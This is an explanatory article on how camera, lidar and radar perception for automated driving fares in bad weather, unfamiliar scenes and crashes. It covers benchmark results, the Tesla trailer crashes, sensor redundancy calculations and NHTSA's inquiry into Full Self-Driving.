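Researchers can add artificial weather to recordings from clear days, which keeps the scenes the same. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, creating nuScenes-C and KITTI-C from the validation scenes of nuScenes and KITTI. They defined 27 kinds of corruption at five strengths, altering the lidar points with physical models and the pictures with image filters. RoboBEV and RoboDepth apply similar corruptions to test camera-based detectors and depth networks.

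The table shows mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five strengths. The first three rows come from Dong and colleagues. The next three come from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), which introduces the detector RoboDistill. The last row is Zhao and colleagues' detector.

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
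| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7% | 5.7% | 25.0% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3% | 55.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 54.2% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 68.5% | 62.8% | 66.1% | 54.1% | 64.4% |
| RoboDistill | Cameras | 53.3% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| RoboDistill | Lidar | 65.1% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| RoboDistill | Cameras and lidar | 70.5% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
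| SARFusion | Cameras and lidar | 71.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 68.3% |

Simulated snow nearly disabled the camera detector BEVFormer but lowered the score of the lidar detector CenterPoint by only 3.4 points. In fog, CenterPoint lost a larger share of its score (26%) than BEVFormer did (21%), which is consistent with the physics.

RoboDistill's camera-only version lost at most 2.4 points in any of the four conditions. Its developers first trained the image network to reconstruct clean driving images from degraded ones. The small loss suggests that most of BEVFormer's collapse in snow came from how it processed the altered images, which still contained the information it needed. However, RoboDistill was trained on the same 27 kinds of corruption that the benchmark uses, so the result is weak evidence about snow that looks different. The benchmark's filters may also be too mild, because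 BEVFormer lost nothing in "strong sun", and a low sun that saturates part of the image would almost certainly reduce its accuracy.

Fusing sensors can give worse results than using the best one alone. On KITTI-C, the fused detector Focals Conv scored 85.9% on cars in clear images, and the best lidar-only detector, PV-RCNN, scored 84.4%. In simulated fog, Focals Conv fell to 44.6% and PV-RCNN to 79.5%. In snow, they scored 34.8% and 52.4%. Focals Conv had learned to rely on clean images. When RoboDistill's developers gave it their pretrained image network, its score in fog rose to 81.7%, so the drop came from how the original detector processed its data. Networks can also depend too heavily on lidar. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that most fusion methods failed when something disrupted the lidar input.

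SARFusion selects the cameras, the lidar or both for each object. In simulated fog, it scored almost 8 points higher than the next-best detector in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. *DepthFusion* (2025) describes another fused detector, which lost less than 3 points in simulated weather.

### Tests with recorded weather

Simulated weather cannot reproduce every problem on a real road, such as slush on a sensor, but nuScenes includes some real night and rain scenes. Zhijian Liu and colleagues at MIT used them to compare detectors when they presented BEVFusion in 2022. From day to night, a camera-only detector fell from an mAP of 33.7% to 13.5%, a lidar-only one from 62.8% to 35.4%, and BEVFusion from 68.5% to 42.8%. Darkness doesn't weaken lidar, so its drop must have other causes. nuScenes has few night scenes, and some classes of object hardly appear in them. These causes also account for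 part of the camera-only detector's proportionally larger loss. In rain, which is mostly light in nuScenes, the camera-only detector lost nothing and the lidar-only one lost about 4 points.

K-Radar, a Korean dataset, covers worse weather. It contains 58 drives in conditions from clear to heavy snow, recorded with cameras, lidar and a "4D" radar, which also measures height. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) tests one fusion design with different sets of sensors. The table gives the average precision for sedans at an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.5.

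| Sensors | Normal | Rain | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 5.9% | – | – | – |
| Radar | 13.2% | 18.1% | 59.5% | 30.7% |
| Lidar | 38.5% | 37.1% | 67.8% | 35.4% |
| Camera and radar | 22.6% | 23.1% | 66.2% | 39.3% |
| Camera and lidar | 52.3% | 45.7% | 79.4% | 42.7% |
| Lidar and radar | 49.0% | 48.2% | 81.4% | 50.1% |
| All three | 50.5% | 49.1% | 81.5% | 50.0% |

All the sensor sets with a fog score did best in fog, so the foggy drives were evidently easier in other ways, and only scores in the same column can be compared fairly. Lidar scored almost three times as high as radar in normal weather, but only 35.4% against radar's 30.7% in heavy snow. Adding a camera to lidar still raised the score in heavy snow by 7 points, so the images contained useful information, but adding one to lidar and radar together made no difference. The camera-only score is very low even in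 normal weather, and there is none for rain, fog or snow. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to the best camera networks, which do much better on nuScenes.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (*RAF*, 2026) sorted K-Radar's drives by the state of the camera image instead of the weather. The image was completely clear in 21 drives and partly obscured in 28. In 9 drives, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no objects were visible. They added a camera to two detectors that use lidar and radar, first with ordinary joint training and then with their own method, RAF. Their scores require the same overlap but measure it only on the ground, so they are higher.

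| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR (lidar and radar) | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF (lidar and radar) | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| 3D-LRF with camera and RAF | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

When the image shows nothing, a fused system can at best ignore it. Ordinary fusion did not ignore it, and adding the camera lowered the scores by 3 and 13 points. RAF estimates how reliable each part of the image is and gives less weight to the unreliable parts. To train it, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean, noisy or mixed, and had the network compare image features with lidar and radar features from the same place. RAF recovered almost all of the loss in fully obscured images and produced a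 gain in partly obscured ones. A camera-only system would have had no usable images in the fully obscured drives, however good its software.

The same experiments show that lidar remains useful in bad weather. Adding lidar to a camera-radar detector called CRN raised the overall score from 41.5% to 66.4%, and the score in heavy snow from 40.4% to 49.1%.

Multi-sensor systems also struggle in weather that was missing from their training data. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained detectors on K-Radar's normal, rainy and sleety drives and tested them on the others. L4DR, which combines lidar and radar, scored 68.3% in normal weather but 31.7% in heavy snow. The radar-only RTNH fell only from 35.6% to 31.6%. InterFusion, which also combines lidar and radar, scored 24.4% in heavy snow. In tests by Park and colleagues,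 where the training data included heavy snow, L4DR scored 53.8% in those conditions. The set-ups differ, but much of L4DR's drop probably came from unfamiliar weather, a problem that more varied training data can correct. Li, Geng and colleagues' own method, which uses radar to restore the lidar features, raised the score in unfamiliar snow to only 35.9%.

For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues recorded scenes in fog and snow with a camera, lidar, radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which sends out near-infrared flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. Their network gave each sensor more weight where its data contained more detail, because fog makes parts of an image nearly uniform. It outperformed earlier fusion methods by more than 8% in average precision on hard scenes.

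### Depth networks at night and in fog

General-purpose depth networks have improved quickly on daytime scenes, but much of that progress does not carry over to night. *OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2026) tested these networks on recorded driving scenes that were not in their training data. The table gives average relative errors after rescaling each output to fit the true distances, so they exclude errors of scale.

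| Scenes | Depth Anything V2 | OpenDepth |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, day | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| nuScenes, night | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| RobotCar, night | 23.9% | 17.0% |
| DrivingStereo, cloudy | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| DrivingStereo, rain | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| DrivingStereo, fog | 10.3% | 8.5% |

Both networks had at least twice as much error at night as on KITTI by day. Errors were lower in fog than on cloudy days, but fog probably doesn't make depth easier to estimate. The scenes differ, and the true distances come from lidar, which may measure only nearby surfaces in fog. These scores therefore cannot show how well a network judges the distance of a faint car at the edge of visibility.

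OpenDepth owes part of its lead to training on degraded images. Zhang and colleagues made a darker, noisier copy of each training image, sometimes adding fog, snow or blur, and trained the network to give both versions the same depth map. This cut the error on nuScenes night scenes from 18.0% to 16.6%. They then added training to produce similar internal features for both versions and to reconstruct the clean image from the degraded one, which lowered the error to 14.5%. All three results used the same cameras, so at least 19% of the original error was due to how the images were processed.

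Training of this kind has clear limits. DepthAnything-AC, which adapts Depth Anything V2 to bad conditions in a similar way, reduced the night error on nuScenes only from 20.0% to 19.8%. On artificially darkened KITTI images, OpenDepth's error was 12.6%, twice its error on the originals, although it was trained partly on darkened images. *Adapting Depth Anything to Adverse Imaging Conditions with Events* (2026) concludes that the quality of the input signal "remains the ultimate bottleneck". Its method adds an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel.

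### Longer histories

A camera-only system can also collect more light by combining frames. Averaging ten frames, a third of a second of video, roughly triples the signal relative to random noise. The signal from the pedestrian 200 metres away in fog would rise from about the level of the noise to about three times that level. But in that time a person crossing the road moves about 47 centimetres, roughly their own width. Unless the software aligns the frames with this movement, which it cannot yet detect, the person blurs into the background.

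Past frames help more when something such as a snowflake, a wiper or oncoming headlights hides an object only briefly. They do not help when a fault, such as mud on the lens, stays in the same place in every frame.

### Tesla's "photon counting"

Tesla said on its April 2025 earnings call that its software lets cameras handle fog, glare and pitch-black conditions "by direct photon counting" (investanswers, 2025, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*).

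The phrase appears to mean that the network takes the sensor's raw readings as input, as Tesla's occupancy network already did in 2022. In most cameras, an image signal processor turns these readings into a picture for people, smoothing out noise and compressing thousands of brightness levels into 256. Conventional camera sensors measure the total charge that builds up in each pixel rather than counting individual photons.

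Using raw sensor readings instead of processed images can help in glare. Suppose a sensor has 4,096 levels, and a car in front of a low sun reads 3,700 against a background of 3,900. A processor that turns everything above 3,000 white would erase the car, while the raw readings keep the 200-level difference. At night, raw readings also keep faint differences that noise removal would smooth away. But if the sun pushes both the car and the background past the sensor's maximum of 4,095, their readings are identical, and only a shorter exposure or another sensor could have recorded the car.

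The gain is smaller in fog. Random variation in the light itself limits detection of the pedestrian at 200 metres. That variation is also present in the original readings, so measuring the light more finely would not make the person distinguishable from the noise.

Tesla also used the term "direct photon counting" in a letter to NHTSA, which was investigating crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility. The letter asked the agency to keep confidential a submission that included data captured with this method in low visibility. Tesla has not published a comparison of its network with and without the image processor, so outsiders cannot tell how much the method improves detection in glare, darkness or fog.

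## Unfamiliar objects and places

Even in clear daylight, a network can misjudge a scene that differs from its training data, because it relies on a prior learned from other scenes. Lidar measures an object's distance whether or not the object is familiar. But software must still infer what the object is, whether it is hard and whether it will move, and with any sensor those inferences depend on familiar examples.

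### New cameras and new cities

A change of camera is enough to make a prior fail. Suppose a network has learned distances from images with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, and a carmaker installs it behind a lens of 2,000 pixels. A car 40 metres away now looks 1.6 times as tall as the network expects, so the network places it at

40 × 1,250 / 2,000 = 25 m

Changing the camera's height causes a similar error. If the network was trained on images from cameras 1.5 metres above the road and runs on a van with cameras at 2.1 metres, objects in the image touch the road farther below the horizon. Using that cue alone, the network would estimate that the car at 40 metres is 29 metres away.

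Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, measured the effect by training the camera-only detector BEVDepth on one driving dataset and testing it on another, using the nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft datasets. The table gives mAP for a single "car" category within 50 metres.

| Training → test | Trained on the test dataset | Transferred unchanged | Transferred with CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 55.2% | 4.0% | 38.1% |
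| Waymo → nuScenes | 47.5% | 3.2% | 34.9% |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 60.2% | 11.2% | 37.5% |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 47.5% | 10.2% | 30.3% |

Without adaptation, the detector was nearly useless on a new dataset. CoIn3D recovered 54% to 72% of the lost score. Progress has been steady but is slowing. In transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, a 2023 method reached 29.7% and a 2024 method reached 34.9%.

Most of the recovery came from correcting for focal length. An object covers four times as many pixels when the focal length doubles, so Kuang and colleagues divided the network's image features by the square of the focal length. They also gave the network the point where each pixel's line of sight would meet flat ground, and trained it on images rendered from randomly chosen camera positions. The rendered images alone left the score on Waymo's data at 4.1%. Adding the focal-length correction raised it to 33.2%,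 and adding the remaining camera information raised it to 38.1%. Engineers know the focal length of every camera they install, so most of the original loss came from how the system processed the images.

These tests changed the streets, the cars and the labelling rules along with the cameras. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) isolates the effect of camera placement by rendering identical simulated scenes from different camera arrangements. Changing the arrangement alone affected performance substantially, though the size of the effect depended on the network's design. A company can avoid much of this problem by keeping its cameras in the same places, as Tesla did when it gave the Cybercab the Model Y's layout.

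Depth networks also lose accuracy with new cameras, mainly because they misjudge the scale of the scene, as in the *UniMetric* tests.

Lidar detectors have trouble with new places too. In 2020, Yan Wang and colleagues at Cornell found that detectors lost much of their accuracy when moved between datasets from different countries, mainly because car sizes differed. The lidar points were in the right places, but a detector trained on German cars drew boxes too small for American ones. Correcting for the average car size recovered much of the loss. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) studies the same problem on drones and four-legged robots, using more than 51,000 lidar scans, and finds that detectors trained on data collected from cars need adapting to these viewpoints as well.

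### Rare classes

Measuring distance does little to help a detector classify objects that were rare in its training data. A lidar-only detector in *FOMO-3D* (2026) has an mAP of 76.3% on the common classes in nuScenes and 10.6% on the rare ones. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that CenterPoint, an older lidar detector, scored 67.6% on ordinary vehicles, 46.5% on pedestrians, 3.9% on dogs and 0.5% each on strollers and wheelchairs in the 26-class Argoverse 2 dataset.

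The lidar may have detected the strollers despite the 0.5% score. The benchmark counts a stroller labeled as a pedestrian as a miss, but the car would still avoid it. The wrong label matters more when it changes the car's prediction of how the object will move.

Cameras have an advantage with unfamiliar objects because the web contains an enormous number of captioned photographs, and nothing comparable exists for lidar. *FOMO-3D* combines lidar with OWL, an image detector trained on a wide range of pictures. Its gains were largest on rare classes, and much of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced OWL with a detector trained only on driving images. The images were less useful for judging distance. Another fusion method, which used a single-image depth network to locate OWL's detections, did worse at long range, where the depth errors grew.

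Camera-only detectors face the same shortage of examples. *SemLT3D* (2026) adds that detection is also hard because different classes can look alike and objects of one class can look very different. Its method transfers knowledge about the meaning of each class into the detector. This improved every detector it was tried on across 18 classes, including children and emergency vehicles.

### Obstacles without a label

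Occupancy networks can mark space as filled without identifying the object there, but *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) reports that most of them assign unknown objects to a known class. If a network labels a sofa in the road as a car, for example, the planning software may predict that the sofa will move. The paper's network also flags objects that do not fit the training data.

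Networks that learn shape separately from class can be much better at predicting shape than class. *LegoOcc++* (2026) describes a network trained on indoor scenes with labels that recorded only which cells were filled. Its IoU for filled cells was 59.5%, higher than that of every network in the comparison that had also learned from class labels. Its mIoU, which requires the right class, was 21.1%. On nuScenes, an earlier version trained without lidar labels had an mIoU of 14.2% from a single frame, compared with about 45% for the best camera-only networks trained on lidar-based labels.

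Researchers can also withhold some classes from training and test whether a network recognises them. *O3N* (2026) trains a network on labelled base classes, and the network then identifies new classes by comparing each cell's features with their names. The test data come from a robot dog on a campus and a simulated pedestrian, in grids that reach only 12.8 metres, so the test is more relevant to slow robots than to cars.

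### Collections of rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests driving in unusual situations found in Waymo's recordings. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a model that handles images and text picked out 6,888 miles. Reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one in every 3,100 miles searched. The published dataset has 4,021 segments in 11 categories, including special vehicles and debris such as furniture or animals. Some of the cities appear only in the test data, so a network cannot have learned their streets.

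Xu and colleagues argue that NAVSIM's score doesn't suit such events because it needs the exact position of every obstacle, which nobody can mark for a flock of birds, and penalizes a car for leaving the road even to avoid a crash. Instead, they had experts rate several possible paths from 0 to 10. The search rules relied on automatic labels, including detected objects, so if Waymo's software missed an object completely, the rules would probably have missed the event too.

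*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a similar collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes, including road closures, accidents and construction zones. It reports that models that write out their reasoning do not reliably drive according to it. A car may therefore recognise an unusual scene and still respond incorrectly.

### The trailers in Florida

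On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 miles per hour into the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. On March 1, 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing trailer at 69 miles per hour in Delray Beach. Each car passed under the trailer, and both drivers died. Both cars had a forward radar, although critics often cite the crashes as failures of camera-only driving.

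The software's design prevented the radar from making up for the camera. According to the NTSB, the 2016 car could brake automatically for an object that the camera had not recognised as a vehicle only if the camera and radar both detected it. The recorded data show no sign that the car identified the truck. NHTSA (2017) explains that the camera's software had learned from images of the rear of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was set up for traffic moving in the same direction as the car.

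A truck crossing at a right angle also looks like a fixed object to radar. After the crash, Musk said that Tesla's radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking.

Three years later the outcome was the same. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), Tesla told investigators that the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that the camera's and radar's detections never matched. The automatic braking still required the two to match.

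Tesla attributed the first crash, which happened in daylight, to a white trailer against a bright sky. Miller applies this explanation to both crashes, but it cannot explain the second, which happened at 6:17 a.m., before dawn, on an unlit stretch of road.

Unfamiliarity is the better explanation for the first crash. The camera system lacked training examples of trailers seen from the side, which engineers can supply. A lidar could have measured the trailer's flat side without such examples, although software that required a match with the camera might have ignored the lidar too. Tesla was not unusual in this respect, since none of the manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed had designed the automatic braking in cars up to the 2016 model year to respond to crossing traffic. The NTSB blamed both crashes on the truck drivers' failure to yield and the car drivers' inattention.

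### An overturned truck

On June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a box truck lying on its side on a freeway in Taiwan. The weather was clear, and the driver reportedly told police that driver assistance was on. The roof was a pale rectangle without the wheels, lights or number plate by which a network recognises a vehicle. The car had radar, but its software may have filtered out the stationary truck as a sign or a bridge. This crash is weaker evidence than the Florida crashes because no public investigation has shown what the car detected.

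### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober set up a wall painted to match the road and sky behind it. A Tesla drove through it without braking, while a Lexus fitted with a Luminar lidar stopped (George, 2025, *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall*). Both cars had earlier stopped for a dummy of a child.

The Verge then pointed out that Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, that Rober had used several takes and that Luminar had promoted the video. Futurism reported that other critics claimed Rober had disengaged Autopilot just before the impact and should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable software. According to a discussion on the blog 4brad, nobody should expect a driver-assistance system like Autopilot to handle a wall like this.

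Tesla owner Kyle Paul repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older car with Tesla's previous computer failed, while a Cybertruck with the newer one recognised the wall every time, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla fan recreates YouTuber’s Wile E. Coyote test*. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) attributes the improvement to the newer software. The cause is unclear, because the vehicles differed in computer, cameras and software, and an enthusiast ran the test. But neither vehicle had lidar or radar facing the road, so cameras can be enough to detect a painted wall.

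Geometry explains why. A painting reproduces the scene from one position only. Suppose the wall is 40 metres ahead, and the painting shows a tree that seems to be 200 metres away, 200 pixels from the centre of the image. When the car moves one metre forward, a real tree would shift outward by

200 × 1 / 200 = 1 pixel

When the car moves one metre towards the wall from 40 metres away, a painted tree 200 pixels from the image centre shifts by 200 × 1 / 40 = 5 pixels, as does everything else painted at that distance from the centre. At 40 miles per hour, the car covers that metre in 0.06 seconds. It needs about 23 metres to brake to a stop, which leaves almost a second to detect the wall. A network that processes each frame separately would miss this evidence that the scene is flat. A network that compares frames could use it, but real roads almost never contain painted walls, so ordinary training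 does little to make the network rely on motion over appearance. The lidar can detect the wall without comparing frames, because every pulse returns from 40 metres.

### Images on screens

Pictures can also make a car brake when nothing is in its way. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped. Projected images of people also registered as real obstacles. The researchers then built a checker that examined each detected object's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. In their tests, it separated nearly all the fakes from real objects.

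Lidar would show that a pedestrian on a screen is only an image, because the lidar points would form a flat panel. It would help less with a stop sign in an advertisement, because a real sign is also a flat panel. The car has to recognize that such a sign does not apply to it.

### Scenes that confuse lidar

Mirrors and glass break lidar's assumption that a pulse travels straight out and straight back. If a pulse hits a mirrored shopfront 10 metres away, bounces to a parked car 15 metres from the glass and returns by the same route, the lidar records a surface 25 metres away, inside the shop. Software can discard that point if the shopfront's position is known, but clear glass often returns no echo from which to locate it. A pane reflects only about 8% of light that strikes it head-on. At other angles, the reflected light bounces away from the sensor and the rest passes through. A robot may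 therefore mark a glass door as free space.

Steam and exhaust cause the opposite error. On a cold morning, the white plume behind a car or above a manhole can reflect enough lidar light to look like a solid object. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, so if some of the light passes through the plume and returns from a wall behind it, the software can infer that the nearer surface is not solid. But a 5-nanosecond pulse can separate two surfaces only if they are at least 0.75 metres apart, and a dense plume may leave no second echo. Radar passes through steam almost unaffected, and a neural network trained on camera images of steam can identify it.

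Lidar locates an empty plastic bag and a rock of the same size to within a few centimetres, but their shapes alone may not show which one the car can safely drive over. Colour, texture and the way the bag moves in the wind are better evidence, and a network has to learn from examples how to interpret them.

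## Detecting failure, and what independent sensors add

No set of sensors copes with every scene. A car can still be safe with limited sight if its software recognises the limit and slows down or stops in time. Suppose that in fog a car can reliably detect obstacles up to 50 metres ahead, needs half a second to react, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The highest speed v from which it can stop within that distance satisfies

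0.5·v + v² / (2·6) = 50

which gives about 22 metres per second, or just under 50 miles per hour. Now suppose the software assumes a range of 90 metres and the car drives at 30 metres per second, which would be safe if the assumption were right. It detects a stopped truck at 50 metres, covers 15 of them before braking, and still hits the truck at 22 metres per second. A short range only makes the trip slower, but overestimating the range causes crashes.

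Slowing down can also be dangerous. A warehouse robot can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in a freeway lane in fog may be hit from behind. The software therefore has to detect the problem early enough for the car to slow gradually or pull off the road.

### How a network estimates its own uncertainty

Many networks output a confidence with each answer, as VGGT-Ω does for each pixel. A confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is right, so that 90 of every 100 detections with 90% confidence are real. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell found that modern image classifiers were typically overconfident. Rescaling the outputs with a single number, fitted on images kept out of training, corrected most of the overconfidence.

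That correction works only for images like the ones used to fit it. The network described earlier, trained on 95 adults for every five children among figures of the same apparent height, is perfectly calibrated on such data if it outputs "adult" with 95% confidence. Outside a primary school, perhaps half of such figures are children. The pixels look the same, so the network still outputs "adult" with 95% confidence and is wrong half the time.

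Engineers can train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared this with other methods on increasingly corrupted images. Every method's confidence became less reliable as the images differed more from the training data, though groups of networks stayed the most reliable. But the networks in a group all learn from the same examples, so if none of those examples shows a trailer from the side, they may all agree that the road is clear.

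Poor visibility should be easier for a camera system to notice than an unfamiliar object, because fog changes the image in a measurable way. Contrast falls with distance as e^(−3Z/V), where V is the visibility. If lane paint has a contrast of 40% at 20 metres and 16% at 50 metres, then

V = 3 × (50 − 20) / ln(40 / 16) ≈ 98 m

Software can also count the pixels that a low sun has saturated. A camera-only car can therefore measure some of its loss of visibility, at least where it has lane paint to compare and the fog is even.

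A failure detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. It will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one, and drivers will learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the dangerous minutes.

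### Checking one sensor against another

Radar or lidar can check the cameras without relying on the camera network's estimate of its own reliability. If the radar tracks a moving car 120 metres ahead and the camera network detects nothing there, the cameras' range is probably below 120 metres at that moment, and the automated vehicle can slow down. The system can repeat this check with each vehicle the radar detects.

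A radar too coarse to improve the estimated position of a car can still reveal that the camera network has missed the car altogether. Doppler shift helps by showing that an object is moving along the lane, which rules out a bridge or road sign. It does not help with a stopped car, the case that caused trouble for Tesla's old radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but argued that ordinary radar lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. His objection concerns radar as one input to a combined estimate, not as a separate check on the cameras.

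Such a check has gaps. On an empty road in fog, the radar detects no obstacles, so it cannot reveal that the cameras cannot see the road. A disagreement between two sensors does not by itself show which one is wrong. If the car slows whenever either sensor indicates an obstacle, it will also slow for both sensors' false alarms.

### The redundancy calculation

Suppose a car has two subsystems, each able to detect obstacles without the other, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

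(1/10,000)² = 1/100,000,000

or once in 100 million hours. For failures that last only seconds, an overlap at the same moment would be rarer still.

Some events disable both subsystems at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. If p is the failure rate of each subsystem and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With β at 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second is still about one in 100 million, so common causes account for nearly all the risk.

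| Share of failures with a common cause | Both subsystems fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 hours |

If 1% of failures have a common cause, making each subsystem ten times more reliable makes a double failure only about ten times rarer. It would be a hundred times rarer if the subsystems failed independently. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause therefore matters as much as improving either subsystem.

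In fog or against a low sun, two cameras behind the same windshield have a very high share of their failures in common, because both see through the same air and glare. The share is much lower for a camera and a radar. Combining different types of sensor still does not remove every common cause of failure. Packed snow can cover all the sensors, and a power fault can switch them all off. Both subsystems may also pass their results to the same planning software. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar each detected the pedestrian, but the software that handled their detections failed.

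### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, based its plan for driverless cars on this calculation. In a design it calls "True Redundancy", it set out to develop one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only lidar and radar, each with its own complete model of the surroundings. In 2020 it released a video of a test car driving through Jerusalem on cameras alone.

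Independent sensors are attractive mostly because they can shorten testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which would take a hundred test cars a month at ten hours a day. To show that it fails less than once in 100 million hours, they need 300 million hours, or more than 800 years with those cars. If two subsystems fail independently, a company can test each one for a month and multiply their failure rates.

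The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and testing each subsystem separately cannot establish that. To show that common causes account for less than 1% of camera failures, engineers would have to run both subsystems together and observe about 300 camera failures without a simultaneous failure of the lidar and radar. At one camera failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours, or about eight years with the same hundred cars. Staging failures, for example by driving in artificial fog, could shorten this, but only for causes that someone has thought of.

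Lidar and radar also cannot duplicate the whole task, because they do not record whether a traffic light is red or green. They therefore cannot fully replace cameras that fail at a junction. Mobileye itself describes its approach as "camera-first" and treats the cameras' information about lights, signs and lane markings as complementing lidar and radar data. The redundancy calculation therefore applies to finding obstacles and other road users, not to reading signals, signs and markings.

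### Sensors as complements

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said at Y Combinator's Startup School that different types of sensors are "not backups to each other" and that together they give a view "vastly superior to what you get with any one sensor", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He said they also protect against physical failures, such as a leaf or branch blocking a camera.

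A system that combines camera and lidar data early can detect things that two separate subsystems would both miss. Suppose that one in 1,000 dark shapes at the roadside is a pedestrian. The camera records a faint pattern that is 30 times as likely if a pedestrian is there, which raises the probability to 3%. The lidar records a few points that are also 30 times as likely with a pedestrian, so it gives 3% too. Two separate subsystems would both ignore the shape. If the sensors' errors are independent, a fused system can multiply the two factors of 30 to get 900, which raises the probability to 47%, easily enough for the car to slow down.

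The drawback is that one network now processes the data from every sensor, so a single fault can affect how it uses all of them. Park and colleagues saw this when fully obscured camera images made two fused detectors perform worse than the same detectors without a camera. In Mobileye's design, a blinded camera cannot corrupt the lidar-radar subsystem's model.

Mobileye and Waymo both rely on the fact that different sensors make different errors. Mobileye uses this to catch the complete failure of one subsystem, and Waymo uses it mainly to make a better estimate in every frame. A car can do both, with a fused network for driving and a simpler, separate system that only checks for an imminent collision. Waymo's safety report describes a backup collision-avoidance system and a second computer that can bring the car to a stop, so Dolgov's remark doesn't mean that Waymo has no backups.

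### The US inquiry into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has been investigating whether Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driving software Tesla sells to customers, recognises when its cameras cannot see well enough. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, so FSD needs to give a timely warning in situations where a driverless car would need to slow or stop. When Tesla moved to cameras alone in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to give these warnings. The alleged defect is that this system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

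| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | Fatal crash with FSD in use |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detection system |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four reported crashes |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes |
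| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| September 23, 2026 | Extended deadline for eight of the answers |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, lists one death and one injury in the nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 30 metres during one second's warning, and a driver who has to look up and work out what is wrong usually needs more than a second. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

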